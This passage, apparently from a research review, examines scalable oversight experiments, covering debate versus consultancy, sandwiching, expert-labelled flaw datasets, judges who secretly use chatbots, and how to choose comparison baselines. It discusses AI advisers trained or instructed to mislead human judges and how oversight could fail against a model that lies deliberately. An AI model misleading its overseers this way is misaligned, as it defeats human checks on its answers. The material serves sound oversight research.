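| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the improvement in the second row was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = .028). Of the 54 people who were wrong before reading the debate, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. People in the consultancy condition, who heard a single adviser, changed their minds readily, but about as often to the wrong answer (18 of the 41 who were right) as to the right one (16 of the 39 who were wrong).

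Judges' average confidence also rose, from 57 to 73 after consultancy and from 58 to 68 after debate. Confidence was somewhat useful as a guide to accuracy in the debate conditions, where 61.3% of all judgements were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75. A developer could use confidence to decide which verdicts to trust, but would have to discard many of the others.

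### Groups of judges

The researchers also tested whether several judges would do better than one. After the experiment, they formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and answered separately. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident judges were given more weight, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it. Both improvements were significant (p = .028).

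These are the highest final figures among the group methods that Carro and colleagues tested with people, but voting may have contributed little. In a largely overlapping set of responses, 61.3% of individual judgements were already correct after the debate. Weighted voting produced the correct verdict in 47 groups, only two more than simple voting. The researchers also built the groups from existing responses, so a new experiment would have to confirm the result.

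Discussion with other participants left people's accuracy almost unchanged, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion had larger effects among models, and these depended on the make-up of the group. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In mixed groups of seven drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Groups of seven identical models showed no such gain. The models in the mixed groups were also told to adopt different demographic characters, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of characters helped. Groups of seven did not reliably outperform groups of three.

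Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong views may be more persuasive than right ones in groups of identical models. In groups of three, outvoted judges with a correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those with a wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and it reversed in the mixed groups.

### How models judged alone

Without any instruction about what to believe, the individual model judges gave very different results:

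| Model judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate had no clear advantage for that judge.

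The order of the arguments strongly affected the smallest models. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. A researcher who used only one order could have concluded that debate worked very well or very badly for these judges, depending on the order chosen.

The larger models have a different weakness as stand-ins, because they probably knew many of the answers from their training. A debate can raise the accuracy of a judge that starts at 85% by at most 15 percentage points, but can lower it by much more. To get model judges that started out wrong, the researchers instructed some of them to hold a false general belief, such as that nobody had built a working supersonic aircraft. This lowered their starting accuracy, but the researchers also told them to change their view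 if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model may therefore have kept its answer because the arguments didn't persuade it, or because it was still playing the role it had been given.

With these instructions, the results again differed between models. Among judges told to start with a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence was also misleading, because it was higher for answers that matched its assigned belief, even when they were wrong.

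### How far the human result goes

People in the debate condition were right 41.3% of the time at first, ten points below the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because people in the debate group who started with right answers switched much less often than those who started with wrong ones. If they had merely been guessing again, both would have switched equally often.

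The size of debate's advantage is still very uncertain. A rough calculation from the number of correct answers puts final accuracy 9 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy, with a 95% interval from 6 points lower to 24 points higher, but it doesn't account for where each group began. Comparing the changes in accuracy instead gives a difference of 19 points, with an interval from about 2 to 36. That comparison counts all of debate's gain, even though the debate group started from an unusually low accuracy.

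The conditions differed in other ways. Participants could ask questions in the consultancy condition but could only read in the debate condition. Average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. In the consultancy group, 40% of people began with a false general belief, compared with 49% in the debate group. A stricter experiment would assign people to conditions at random and give both groups the same pay and the same opportunity to ask questions.

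The evidence that the benefit carries over to related questions is weaker. After reading about American policy in the 1970s, for example, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. People in this condition answered 58.4% of the final questions correctly (95% interval 49% to 67%), but the test against guessing gave a corrected p-value of 1.0.

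Carro and colleagues argue that the benefit transfers, since final accuracy was almost the same as in the ordinary debate condition. But the comparison is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction, so it can't distinguish full transfer from none. Even a clear result would support only a narrow conclusion, because anyone who learned from the first debate that supersonic airliners had existed could work out the answer to the second question.

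The questions also leave out much of what makes oversight difficult. They are short and factual, and none requires a judge to follow a long chain of reasoning. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have specialists check them. The debaters argued for fixed statements, but a system in training could search for the false claim people are most likely to believe.

The study is still unusually direct evidence for the third premise. People improved after debate, but most of the models did not. Researchers could not have inferred the human result by averaging the model results or by choosing the model that seemed most like a person.

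### Deciding what to test on people

A model judge's score is a poor reason to reject a method meant for people, because the result can depend on which model is the judge. A developer who had tested debate only with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge would have dropped it, even though a test with GPT-5.2 would have favored keeping it. It is safer to reject a method when the help it gives the judge is bad. If a critic rarely finds the planted errors, or objects to sound answers as often as faulty ones, its verdicts are of little use to any judge, human or model.

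| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the critic find the faults, and how often does it raise false alarms? | A comparison with the known faults |
| Does the order of arguments, an ambiguous question or a leaked answer distort the results? | Model judges can reveal many such problems, but people may have others |
| Which of many prompts, lengths or numbers of rounds deserve a closer look? | Several different model judges, as a provisional guide |
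| Do people's verdicts become more accurate, and by how much? | People |
| Do people check the help, ignore it or believe it without checking? | People |
| Does discussion or voting improve people's decisions? | People |
| Will people resist a system that is trying to mislead them? | People, with a system that is really trying |

Suppose a developer has ten designs for a critic. Scoring their critiques against planted errors might eliminate five. Several model judges, shown the arguments in both orders, could then reveal faults in the procedure and help to choose three of the remaining five for a human experiment. The developer should include at least one design that the model judges rated poorly. If people do well with it, the judges predicted human results badly, and the developer will learn this before relying on them again.

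If people and models repeatedly rank the designs the same way, the developer can rely on the models when making small changes between human experiments. That agreement holds only for the tasks, judges and kinds of help that the developer has tested. A new type of question or a more persuasive adviser calls for another trial with people.

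## Choosing the task and the judges

An experiment on noticing harm needs faults that the experimenter knows about but the judges cannot easily see. These requirements conflict because judges will often catch a fault without help if it is obvious enough for everyone to agree on, while the experimenter cannot label a fault that nobody can find. Experimenters usually solve this by giving themselves an advantage over the judges, such as expert knowledge, more time, a document the judges don't have, or having inserted the fault themselves.

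### Sandwiching step by step

Most of this research uses sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, had learned from a great deal of medical text. Cotra thought it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it wrote what a random internet user might have written. She asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know they had succeeded. She suggested practising on tasks that experts can still check.

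Translation between English and French is one of her examples. The experiment would go roughly like this:

1. People fluent in both languages train a model with their own translations and ratings. This shows how well the model can do under good supervision.
2. People who speak only English, perhaps with a dictionary, try to get equally good translations from the model. The bilingual speakers may not help, but another model may explain words or question a translation.
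3. The English speakers stop when they are confident that the model translates well.
4. Only then do the bilingual speakers check the translations and compare them with the standard they set at the start.
5. If the translations fall short, the researchers revise the method and try again.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, call the non-experts' attempts the inner loop and the researchers' revisions the outer loop. They want a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because if a model outperformed every expert, nobody could do the final check.

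Most experiments simplify the design. Bowman and colleagues let participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and they scored the answers against an existing key instead of hiring experts. These changes make an experiment much cheaper, but using an answer key favours questions with known answers. Cotra was more interested in tasks with no simple score, such as giving advice or telling stories.

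### Where the correct answers come from

| Source of ground truth | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that experts have answered | A surgery exam question with its official answer | Cheap, and many already exist | The key may be wrong, or the model may have seen it in training |
| A source text hidden from the judge | A claim about a story that only the AI can read | Anyone with the text can check the claim | The judge's ignorance is artificial |
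| Faults planted in good answers | A correct program with one condition reversed | The experimenter knows exactly what is wrong and where | The fault may not resemble a model's own mistakes |
| Real model errors that experts have marked | A legal argument with a lawyer's note on each false sentence | The model really made these mistakes | Slow and expensive, and experts disagree or miss things |

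Hiding a text is convenient because the judges can be ordinary readers. They would do well if they had the text, so the experiment imitates a lack of information more closely than a lack of understanding. Someone checking an advanced proof may have every page and still not understand it.

An answer key gives the right answer but doesn't show where the reasoning behind a wrong answer fails. A judge might reject a wrong diagnosis because of a harmless remark about the patient's age and still be marked correct.

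### Annotated errors in FindTheFlaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of long answers that experts checked for soundness, in most cases recording any flaws.

| Dataset | Material | Origin of the faults | Who checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems in mathematics, science, engineering and finance | GPT-4 inserted an error into an expert's solution | The researchers reviewed and corrected each one |
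| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 very difficult science questions | GPT-4 drafted a deceptive solution, which experts usually revised | 20 specialists, 17 with a relevant PhD |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 inserted a subtle bug into half of the programs | Automatic tests and two programmers |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own wrong answers | Two clinicians, plus the exam key |
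| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language | Errors that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made while arguing for assigned answers | Two or three specialists for every sentence |

For the science questions, the researchers asked specialists for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the web and use a calculator. Each flawed solution also needed a clear first error, so that other experts would point to the same step.

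In surgery and Lojban, CELS counted a sentence as flawed if both reviewers objected to it, correct if neither did, and ambiguous if only one did. The researchers left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, which removed 479 of the 2,383 surgery sentences. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the discarded sentences may include some of the hardest ones to judge.

Adversarial MedQA shows how unreliable expert checking can be. The clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question, but each agreed with the official answer only 51–59% of the time. The researchers set aside 97 questions on which neither clinician chose the official answer. Some of the disagreement may have come from asking mostly British doctors about an American exam. The clinicians could also see GPT-4's answer, which was usually wrong, as they worked.

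Knowing how accurate the model was may also have affected how often the clinicians agreed with it. Partway through, the researchers told them that it got only about 20% of such questions right. One clinician, who answered all 319 questions, agreed with the model on 69% of them before being told and 58% afterward. The other clinicians' rate of agreement hardly changed.

Experts can avoid some of this influence by recording their own answers before they see the model's. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos first alone and then with AI advice. A researcher decided the correct ratings after reading the AI's comments, which could have biased those ratings in the AI's favour. The study therefore also compared the AI with the experts' average rating from before they saw any advice.

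The notes on individual errors are expensive to make, but they show differences that can't be seen from a simple verdict. On the science questions, GPT-4o correctly classified 70% of solutions as sound or flawed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 75%. When Recchia and colleagues had another model check these models' explanations against the known errors, GPT-4o had found the right error in 41% of the flawed solutions and Claude in 65%.

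### Why planted faults differ from real ones

Planted faults can be less varied than natural ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared real students' programs with a model's imitations. Annotators took 84% of the imitations for human work, but as a group the imitations were less varied. About two-thirds of them contained either a faulty condition or a mistake at the boundary of a range, while 28% of the real students' programs had errors that fitted none of the study's named categories. The study looked at students' errors rather than language models' errors, but an experimenter who asks a model for "a subtle bug" could easily get the same narrow selection.

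Planting flaws can also make the assistance look more effective than it is. Suppose a model has learned that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, and an experimenter deletes the warning from its answer. A critic built from the same model will probably catch the omission, because it has learned the same fact. If the model had left out the warning because it had never learned of the danger, the critic would probably miss the omission.

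Experimenters often choose planted faults that are hard to detect. Recchia and colleagues kept only the Python bugs that GPT-4 had failed to spot, and their science specialists were trying to deceive. A model's everyday mistakes aren't selected this way unless its training rewarded convincing errors, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their planted faults may differ from those of a deceptive model.

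Making the test fair narrows the selection further. *EduPanel* replaced some of the AI's ratings with wrong ones, but used only errors that an expert could confirm from the video, which left 26. Without such a rule, judges could lose marks for missing errors they had no way to check, but many real errors are of that kind. An experiment that includes both planted and natural errors, and reports them separately, can at least show whether the help works equally well on each.

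### Recruiting and paying judges

Crowd workers from websites such as Prolific mostly know little about surgery or contract law, so they can serve as non-expert judges. If the judges are doctors, the experiment has to make the task hard in another way, such as by giving them a record too long to read or a case outside their field.

Some recruits will know more than the design assumes. Bowman and colleagues hired two groups of five people, and in each group one person working without the model did far better than the rest (84% against 57% on exam questions, and 89% against 49% on timed reading). The researchers removed both because they no longer fitted the role of non-expert, but admitted that this made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless. A screening test on separate questions, with a cut-off chosen in advance, would avoid making that decision after seeing the scores.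 Invented documents also ensure that nobody has read the answer elsewhere.

A time limit is a simple way to make an easy task hard. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes for questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The limit imitates having too much to check. But help that saves reading time may not help a judge who has read everything and still doesn't understand it.

Pay affects how hard judges try. The participants in that experiment earned at least $20 an hour whether or not they were right, and the researchers thought the participants made a serious effort. Less committed workers on flat pay earn most by skimming, so their low accuracy could reflect boredom rather than how subtle the faults are. A bonus for correct verdicts gives them a reason to check, though it may make them more careful than a rater on an ordinary contract. If nine out of ten answers are sound,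 the bonus also has to be larger for catching faults, because a judge who approves everything will be right 90% of the time.

### Judges who secretly use AI

A bonus also gives judges a reason to cheat. Suppose judges are right 50% of the time unaided and 70% of the time with critiques. If a tenth of the unaided group secretly consults a chatbot and gets 80% right, the group's average rises to 53%, and the apparent benefit of the critiques falls from 20 percentage points to 17.

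Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how often participants use AI in online studies, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, with their Prolific records. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it on a study at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

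Estimates from individual studies are higher. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) examined the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific and concluded that about 9% had submitted text from a chatbot or another outside source, despite measures to deter them. Those people scored up to 1.5 standard deviations above the others. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reported suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in a short survey about drones. The suspected users did worse than the others on a reading question (67% correct against 91%), perhaps because they wrote their long answers with AI and clicked carelessly through the rest. Hidden AI use could therefore raise or lower a group's accuracy.

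*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) screened out 38% of the people who started an annotation task because they had selected and copied text, but that figure is not an estimate of AI use, since people also copy text to look up a word. Fully automated respondents seem to be a smaller problem. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports a comparison of recruitment platforms that found very little sign of them outside Mechanical Turk, where the figure was 16%, and many of those were probably old-fashioned scripted bots.

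The 1% figure is an average over more than 127,000 studies of every kind, and the rate is probably higher in oversight experiments. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI use was more likely in longer and better-paid tasks. Their data also covered only ChatGPT, while about three-quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. Multiple-choice questions offer little protection, since about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not screen. The threat of losing payment doesn't seem to deter anyone either. In all 60 cases where the instructions visibly banned AI and the researchers had made a decision about payment, they paid the worker.

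Asking people not to use AI is easy and may help. Xu and Malkin suspected none of the 50 people they asked not to use AI, compared with 4 of the 50 they did not ask, but those numbers are too small to be sure that the request made the difference. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments in which people summarised scientific abstracts. Requests and technical obstacles reduced AI use but did not end it. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 28% of participants of using AI, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question.

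Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which participants should agree to beforehand. Recording keystrokes still misses a judge who reads the answer off a phone. An experimenter could check for that by running a few supervised sessions and seeing whether unaided judges do noticeably worse in them than at home.

### When better models close the gap

A task can stop working for sandwiching within about a year. Recchia and colleagues chose the questions for Adversarial MedQA in 2024 so that GPT-4 would get 80% of them wrong. By early 2025, o3-mini could judge GPT-4's answers correctly 84% of the time. The clinician used for comparison did so 58% of the time and accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Rejecting every answer would have scored 72%.

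Once a model overtakes the experts, their verdict is no longer a dependable check on it. If the assistant is nearly perfect, judges can score well just by copying it. Across the five datasets, experts clearly outperformed every model Recchia and colleagues tested only on the Lojban part of CELS. Those models are now well over a year old, so anyone using that dataset should measure the gap again.

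The experimenter can take the measurement by running a small pilot with the same questions, the same kind of judges and the exact same version of the model as the experiment. Unaided judges should miss many of the faults, experts with plenty of time should find nearly all of them, and the model should fall in between. If the model does too well, the experimenter can switch to a weaker one or insert mistakes into its advice. Planted faults and hidden texts also remain usable after models become better than experts, because the experimenter does not need an expert to discover the answer.

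### A worked design

Suppose a hospital wants a model to write one-page summaries of long patient records. Researchers want to know whether critiques from a second model help non-clinicians notice when a summary leaves out something important, such as a penicillin allergy.

1. Two clinicians read each record, which is fictional, and separately list the facts that a safe summary must contain. The researchers keep the facts that appear on both lists. They do this before the model has written anything.
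2. The model writes the summaries, and the clinicians compare them with the lists. Some will have natural omissions. From some of the complete summaries, the researchers delete one essential fact and smooth over the gap. They lightly reword the rest so that signs of editing give nothing away.
3. The researchers run a pilot with 20 natural omissions, 20 planted ones and 20 complete summaries. Non-clinicians get the record and ten minutes per summary. Clinicians who did not write the lists get as long as they need.
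4. In the main experiment, new judges work on new records, some with critiques and some without. They say whether an essential fact is missing and, if so, which one. The clinicians give them no help.
5. Afterwards, clinicians who do not know which judges had critiques check every omission that the judges named. If a judge has found an essential fact that the original lists missed, the researchers correct the answer key for everyone.

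Suppose that in the pilot the non-clinicians find 12 of the 40 omissions, the critic finds 28 and the new clinicians find 37. The experiment can go ahead, because the critic finds omissions that the judges miss and the clinicians can still check its work. If the non-clinicians had found 35, a critique could not have helped them much. If the clinicians had found only 20, the "essential" facts might not be essential, or the records might be too hard even for experts.

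The researchers should also count the planted and natural omissions separately among the critic's 28 successes. If it found 19 of the 20 planted omissions but only 9 of the 20 natural ones, an experiment with planted omissions alone would make the critiques look far more useful than they would be in the hospital. The 20 complete summaries show how often the critic raises a false alarm.

### Contested values and effects on the user

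Clinicians who agree that a summary should mention a penicillin allergy may still disagree about whether it should encourage a dying patient to try another round of chemotherapy. More medical knowledge might not settle this, because they disagree partly about how to weigh extra weeks of life against suffering. If the researchers treated the majority's view as the correct answer, the experiment would become a test of whether judges agree with the majority. They could still test judges on the factual parts, such as whether the summary left out the side effects of treatment or the option of palliative care.

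Judging a reply's effects on the user raises a different problem. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers rated how well 900 chatbot replies supported the user's agency, meaning control over one's own decisions. Each worker's scores agreed with the average of the others' at only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model's scores came closer to the human average, at 0.58. The researchers say crowd workers are not a source of ground truth here, so even close agreement would not show that a reply had left anyone more or less in control.

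Even accurate summaries could make patients more passive. To test this, the hospital's researchers would have to compare patients who received the summaries with similar patients who did not, measuring, for instance, how well they understood their treatment and how often they asked their doctors about it.

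## Choosing what the assisted judge is compared with

In the hospital example, some judges had critiques and others did not. If the judges with critiques caught more omissions, the hospital would know that critiques help. It would need separate comparisons to learn whether another ten minutes per summary would have helped as much, and whether the critic could have done the job without the judges.

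### What each comparison can show

| Comparison | Explanation that a better score rules out |
|---|---|
| The judge without help | The judges would have done as well anyway |
| The model alone | The model did all the work and the judges added nothing |
| Accepting every answer | The judges could have copied the advice without reading it |
| Consultancy | Any persuasive case would have helped as much |
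| Open consultancy | The model's preferred answer and its reasons would have been enough |
| The judge with equal extra time or a search engine | The judges only needed longer, or more information |

An unaided judge is often the easiest comparison to beat. If the experiment hides a text from the judge, one accurate quotation gives an assisted judge information that an unaided one lacks. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that even when no text is hidden, methods differ in how much information they give the judge, and there is no obvious way to adjust for that.

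The model's score without a judge depends on how researchers ask the question. A model may do much better if it sees a few examples first or reasons in steps, so a fair comparison uses the best score researchers can get. Accepting every answer the judges saw can give a different score, because a model may give one answer to a direct question and another after ten minutes of conversation.

In consultancy, the adviser is wrong about half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it will score about 50%. Open consultancy lets the adviser choose which answer to argue for, so a judge who always agrees with it will be right as often as the adviser is.

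Critiques take time to read, so the comparison should account for the extra time. If judges with critiques spend 15 minutes on a summary and the others spend 10, the experimenter should also give some unaided judges 15 minutes. Judges with a search engine are a sensible comparison group whenever the judges would have one at work.

### Beating consultancy with a method that makes things worse

Suppose an experiment has 200 questions, each with two possible answers. When the model chooses for itself, it answers 160 correctly. Judges who hear it argue accept 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones.

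| Condition | Right answers available | Judges' correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 100 | 80 accepted + 40 wrong answers rejected | 60% |
| Open consultancy | 160 | 128 accepted + 16 wrong answers rejected | 72% |
| New method | – | 150 | 75% |
| Accepting every answer | 160 | 160 | 80% |

A developer who used the model's answers without any judges would get ten more questions right than one who relied on judges using the new method. The method does beat open consultancy, and it beats consultancy by 15 percentage points, which would look like a success in most papers.

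Judges improve on the model only if they catch more wrong answers than they throw out right ones. In open consultancy, these judges caught 16 wrong answers and rejected 32 right ones. In general, judging beats accepting everything when

share of answers that are wrong × proportion of those caught > share that are right × proportion of those rejected

Judges who catch 40% of wrong answers and reject 20% of right ones meet this condition only if the model is right less than two-thirds of the time. If the model is right 95% of the time, judges who catch 40% of its errors meet the condition only if they reject less than about 2% of its right answers.

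Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use the practice of accepting every answer, which they call OpenTrust, to show what is wrong with ranking oversight methods by the judge's accuracy. With a truthful model and weak judges, OpenTrust would beat any real method, even though it is the same as having no oversight. If the model began to give false answers deliberately, the judges would accept every one. A method that does worse than OpenTrust has therefore failed to improve on the current model's answers, but it might still be useful with a less honest model.

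### The dispute over consultancy

Consultancy has the practical advantage of giving judges more errors to catch. If a model is right 95% of the time, an experiment with 100 questions contains only five errors, whereas consultancy produces about 50. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *Confirmation Bias* that this lets researchers study right and wrong advice equally well, and that judges who defer to the adviser will do badly.

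Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that consultancy is too easy to beat. If debate wins, this shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They consider that worth knowing, but it gives little help in choosing between several methods that all beat consultancy. Recchia and colleagues add that a judge who knows a model is usually right may stop looking for its mistakes. Consultancy leaves out this danger because its adviser is wrong half the time, so the judge has no reason to become complacent.

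Fabien Roger proposed replacing ordinary consultancy with open consultancy. In the version in *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024), developers train the adviser to choose an answer and justify it, and they reward it for convincing the judge. If the best case for the right answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, even an AI whose goal is to mislead people gets the most reward by arguing for the right answer. Roger argued that ordinary consultancy needs the same condition to do better than guessing, and that it also makes the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time.

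If the case for the wrong answer is at least as convincing as the case for the right one, open consultancy is worse than ordinary consultancy. A hostile adviser could choose the wrong answer every time, while ordinary consultancy would still be right on about half the questions. Roger replied that anyone who knew this about a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

He also argued that open consultancy could sometimes beat debate. Arguments for right answers might be slightly more convincing on average, while individual arguments vary a lot. If the average advantage is a fifth of a standard deviation, a judge who picks the more convincing of two arguments will be right only 56% of the time. An adviser that knows the right answer but can't predict how convincing each argument will be does best by choosing the right answer every time. Roger gave a 70% probability that open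 consultancy, with a trained adviser, would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories.

A scalable oversight researcher who replied to the post rejected its starting assumption. The researcher argued that someone who knows little mathematics might find an argument that the square root of 3 is rational just as plausible as one that it is irrational. Debate could still help, because each debater can attack the other's argument and the judge has to choose between them. Roger accepted that debate would probably work better than open consultancy for very capable AIs and that he might have overstated the advantage over ordinary consultancy. He thought only experiments could show when the exchange between debaters starts to matter.

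Another researcher, who had used ordinary consultancy, liked the idea of open consultancy. But he thought it should be compared with "open" debate, in which the model also chooses its side. He expected judges to start deferring once the model became fairly reliable. Supervisors might then concentrate on the cases where the model was likely to be wrong, which would bring its chance of being right back towards 50%.

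Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues are wary of open consultancy too, because its score depends on how truthful current models happen to be. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on some school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. A future model might not. They proposed measuring the adviser's incentive instead, with a quantity they call the agent score difference:

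agent score difference = log(judge's belief in the true answer when the AI argues for it) − log(judge's belief in the false answer when the AI argues for that)

If judges give a truthful adviser's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying adviser's answer 0.6, the difference in log probability (natural log) is about 0.29, so an adviser does better by telling the truth. Under OpenTrust, the judge believes both completely, so the difference is zero and accepting every answer gets no credit, however accurate the model is.

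They tried a related version of the measure, which runs from −2 to 2, on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate scored about 1.4, an unassisted judge 1.24, and consultancy, in which the judge talks with one adviser, about 0.3. In this test, consultancy gave the AI much less reason to be truthful than leaving the judge unassisted. No people took part, and the measure assumes that a model told to defend a false answer behaves like one that has decided to lie.

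Ordinary consultancy shows how well judges resist a wrong answer when they have no reason to trust the adviser, while open consultancy shows how they behave with an adviser they expect to be right. Researchers can't simply convert results from one into results for the other, even if they report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, because judges may become more trusting when they know the adviser's record.

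### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment, and much later work builds on its results. They used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which range from school subjects to professional qualifications, and QuALITY questions with a five-minute limit. The assistant was an Anthropic chat model with 52 billion parameters that made frequent mistakes. The results for each task included four people, who each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

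| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best prompting method, the model reasoned through each question 20 times, and the researchers used the reasoning that its reward model scored highest. People working with the model scored about ten points higher than this method on both tasks. The result passes two of the tests above because neither the people nor the model could have done as well alone. By a rough calculation, the assisted scores are uncertain by between 4 and 9 points either way, because the same four people answered the same 100 questions.

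The experiment had no condition with a search engine. Someone who didn't know a legal term could ask the assistant or go without a definition, so the exam result doesn't show whether the assistant was more useful than a web page would have been.

Participants also became overconfident. When the researchers combined the assisted participants' answers to the exam questions by vote, the result had the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those 84 answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept false claims that sounded plausible, and warned against concluding that a simple chat is enough to oversee more capable systems.

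The researchers showed participants the correct answer after every question to help them learn which strategies worked, but a real overseer would rarely have such feedback. The feedback seems to have taught them little, since accuracy with the model rose by less than one point on average between the first and second halves of the task.

### Answering what you know and accepting the rest

Recchia and colleagues obtained the conversations from the 2022 experiment and looked for what successful participants had done. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. People who restarted the conversation, which the instructions had recommended as a way to cross-examine the model, were also less likely to be right. The same patterns appeared in a repeat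 of the experiment with a stronger model.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them. This could explain the participants' scores. Suppose a person knows the answers to 43 of 100 questions and guesses the rest from four options. They would get about 57 right, which is what the participants scored alone. If they instead accept the model's answers to the 57 questions they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those, they gain about 32 correct answers. Their total is then about 75, close to the 75.4% that participants scored with the model.

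The close match is partly luck. Real people are sometimes wrong about what they know, and a model probably does worse on questions that people find hard. But the arithmetic shows that a pair can score at least ten points higher than either member even if no one examines any arguments.

This strategy works because the person knows things that the model does not. Suppose a later model gets 90 of the same questions right, and its ten errors all fall among the 57 that the person can't answer. The person will accept all ten errors, so the pair will score 90%, the same as the model alone. As models learn more of what people know, the person can catch fewer errors this way, although the pair's accuracy keeps rising.

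The message counts are weak evidence that participants behaved this way. People tend to ask more about hard questions and get them wrong more often, so careful questioners would have produced the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy probably contributed to the result. They found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on the reading questions. The strategy would have been little use there, because nobody had time to read the story and few participants could have already known the answer.

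### Study 1: talking to a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that people would find hard to answer from their own knowledge, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the grammar of Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. The 192 participants, recruited through Prolific, answered one question on each subject. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

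The experiment went as follows:

1. Participants gave the probability that each answer was right.
2. Half of them read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.
3. Everyone questioned the model for as long as they liked, using the tactics that the 2022 participants had recommended. They could not search the web.
4. They gave their probabilities again.

Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, a large improvement over working alone. But the model's direct answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all of them. Those who saw no prepared arguments scored 69%, significantly below the model. Those who read both arguments scored 73%, not significantly different from the model or the other group.

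The longer preprint, *Confirmation bias* (2025), gives enough detail to show where the participants did worse than the model. The model's direct answer was wrong on 192 of the questions, one per person, and participants got 72 of these right. The overall score implies that they also got about 100 wrong where the model had been right, so they introduced more errors than they corrected.

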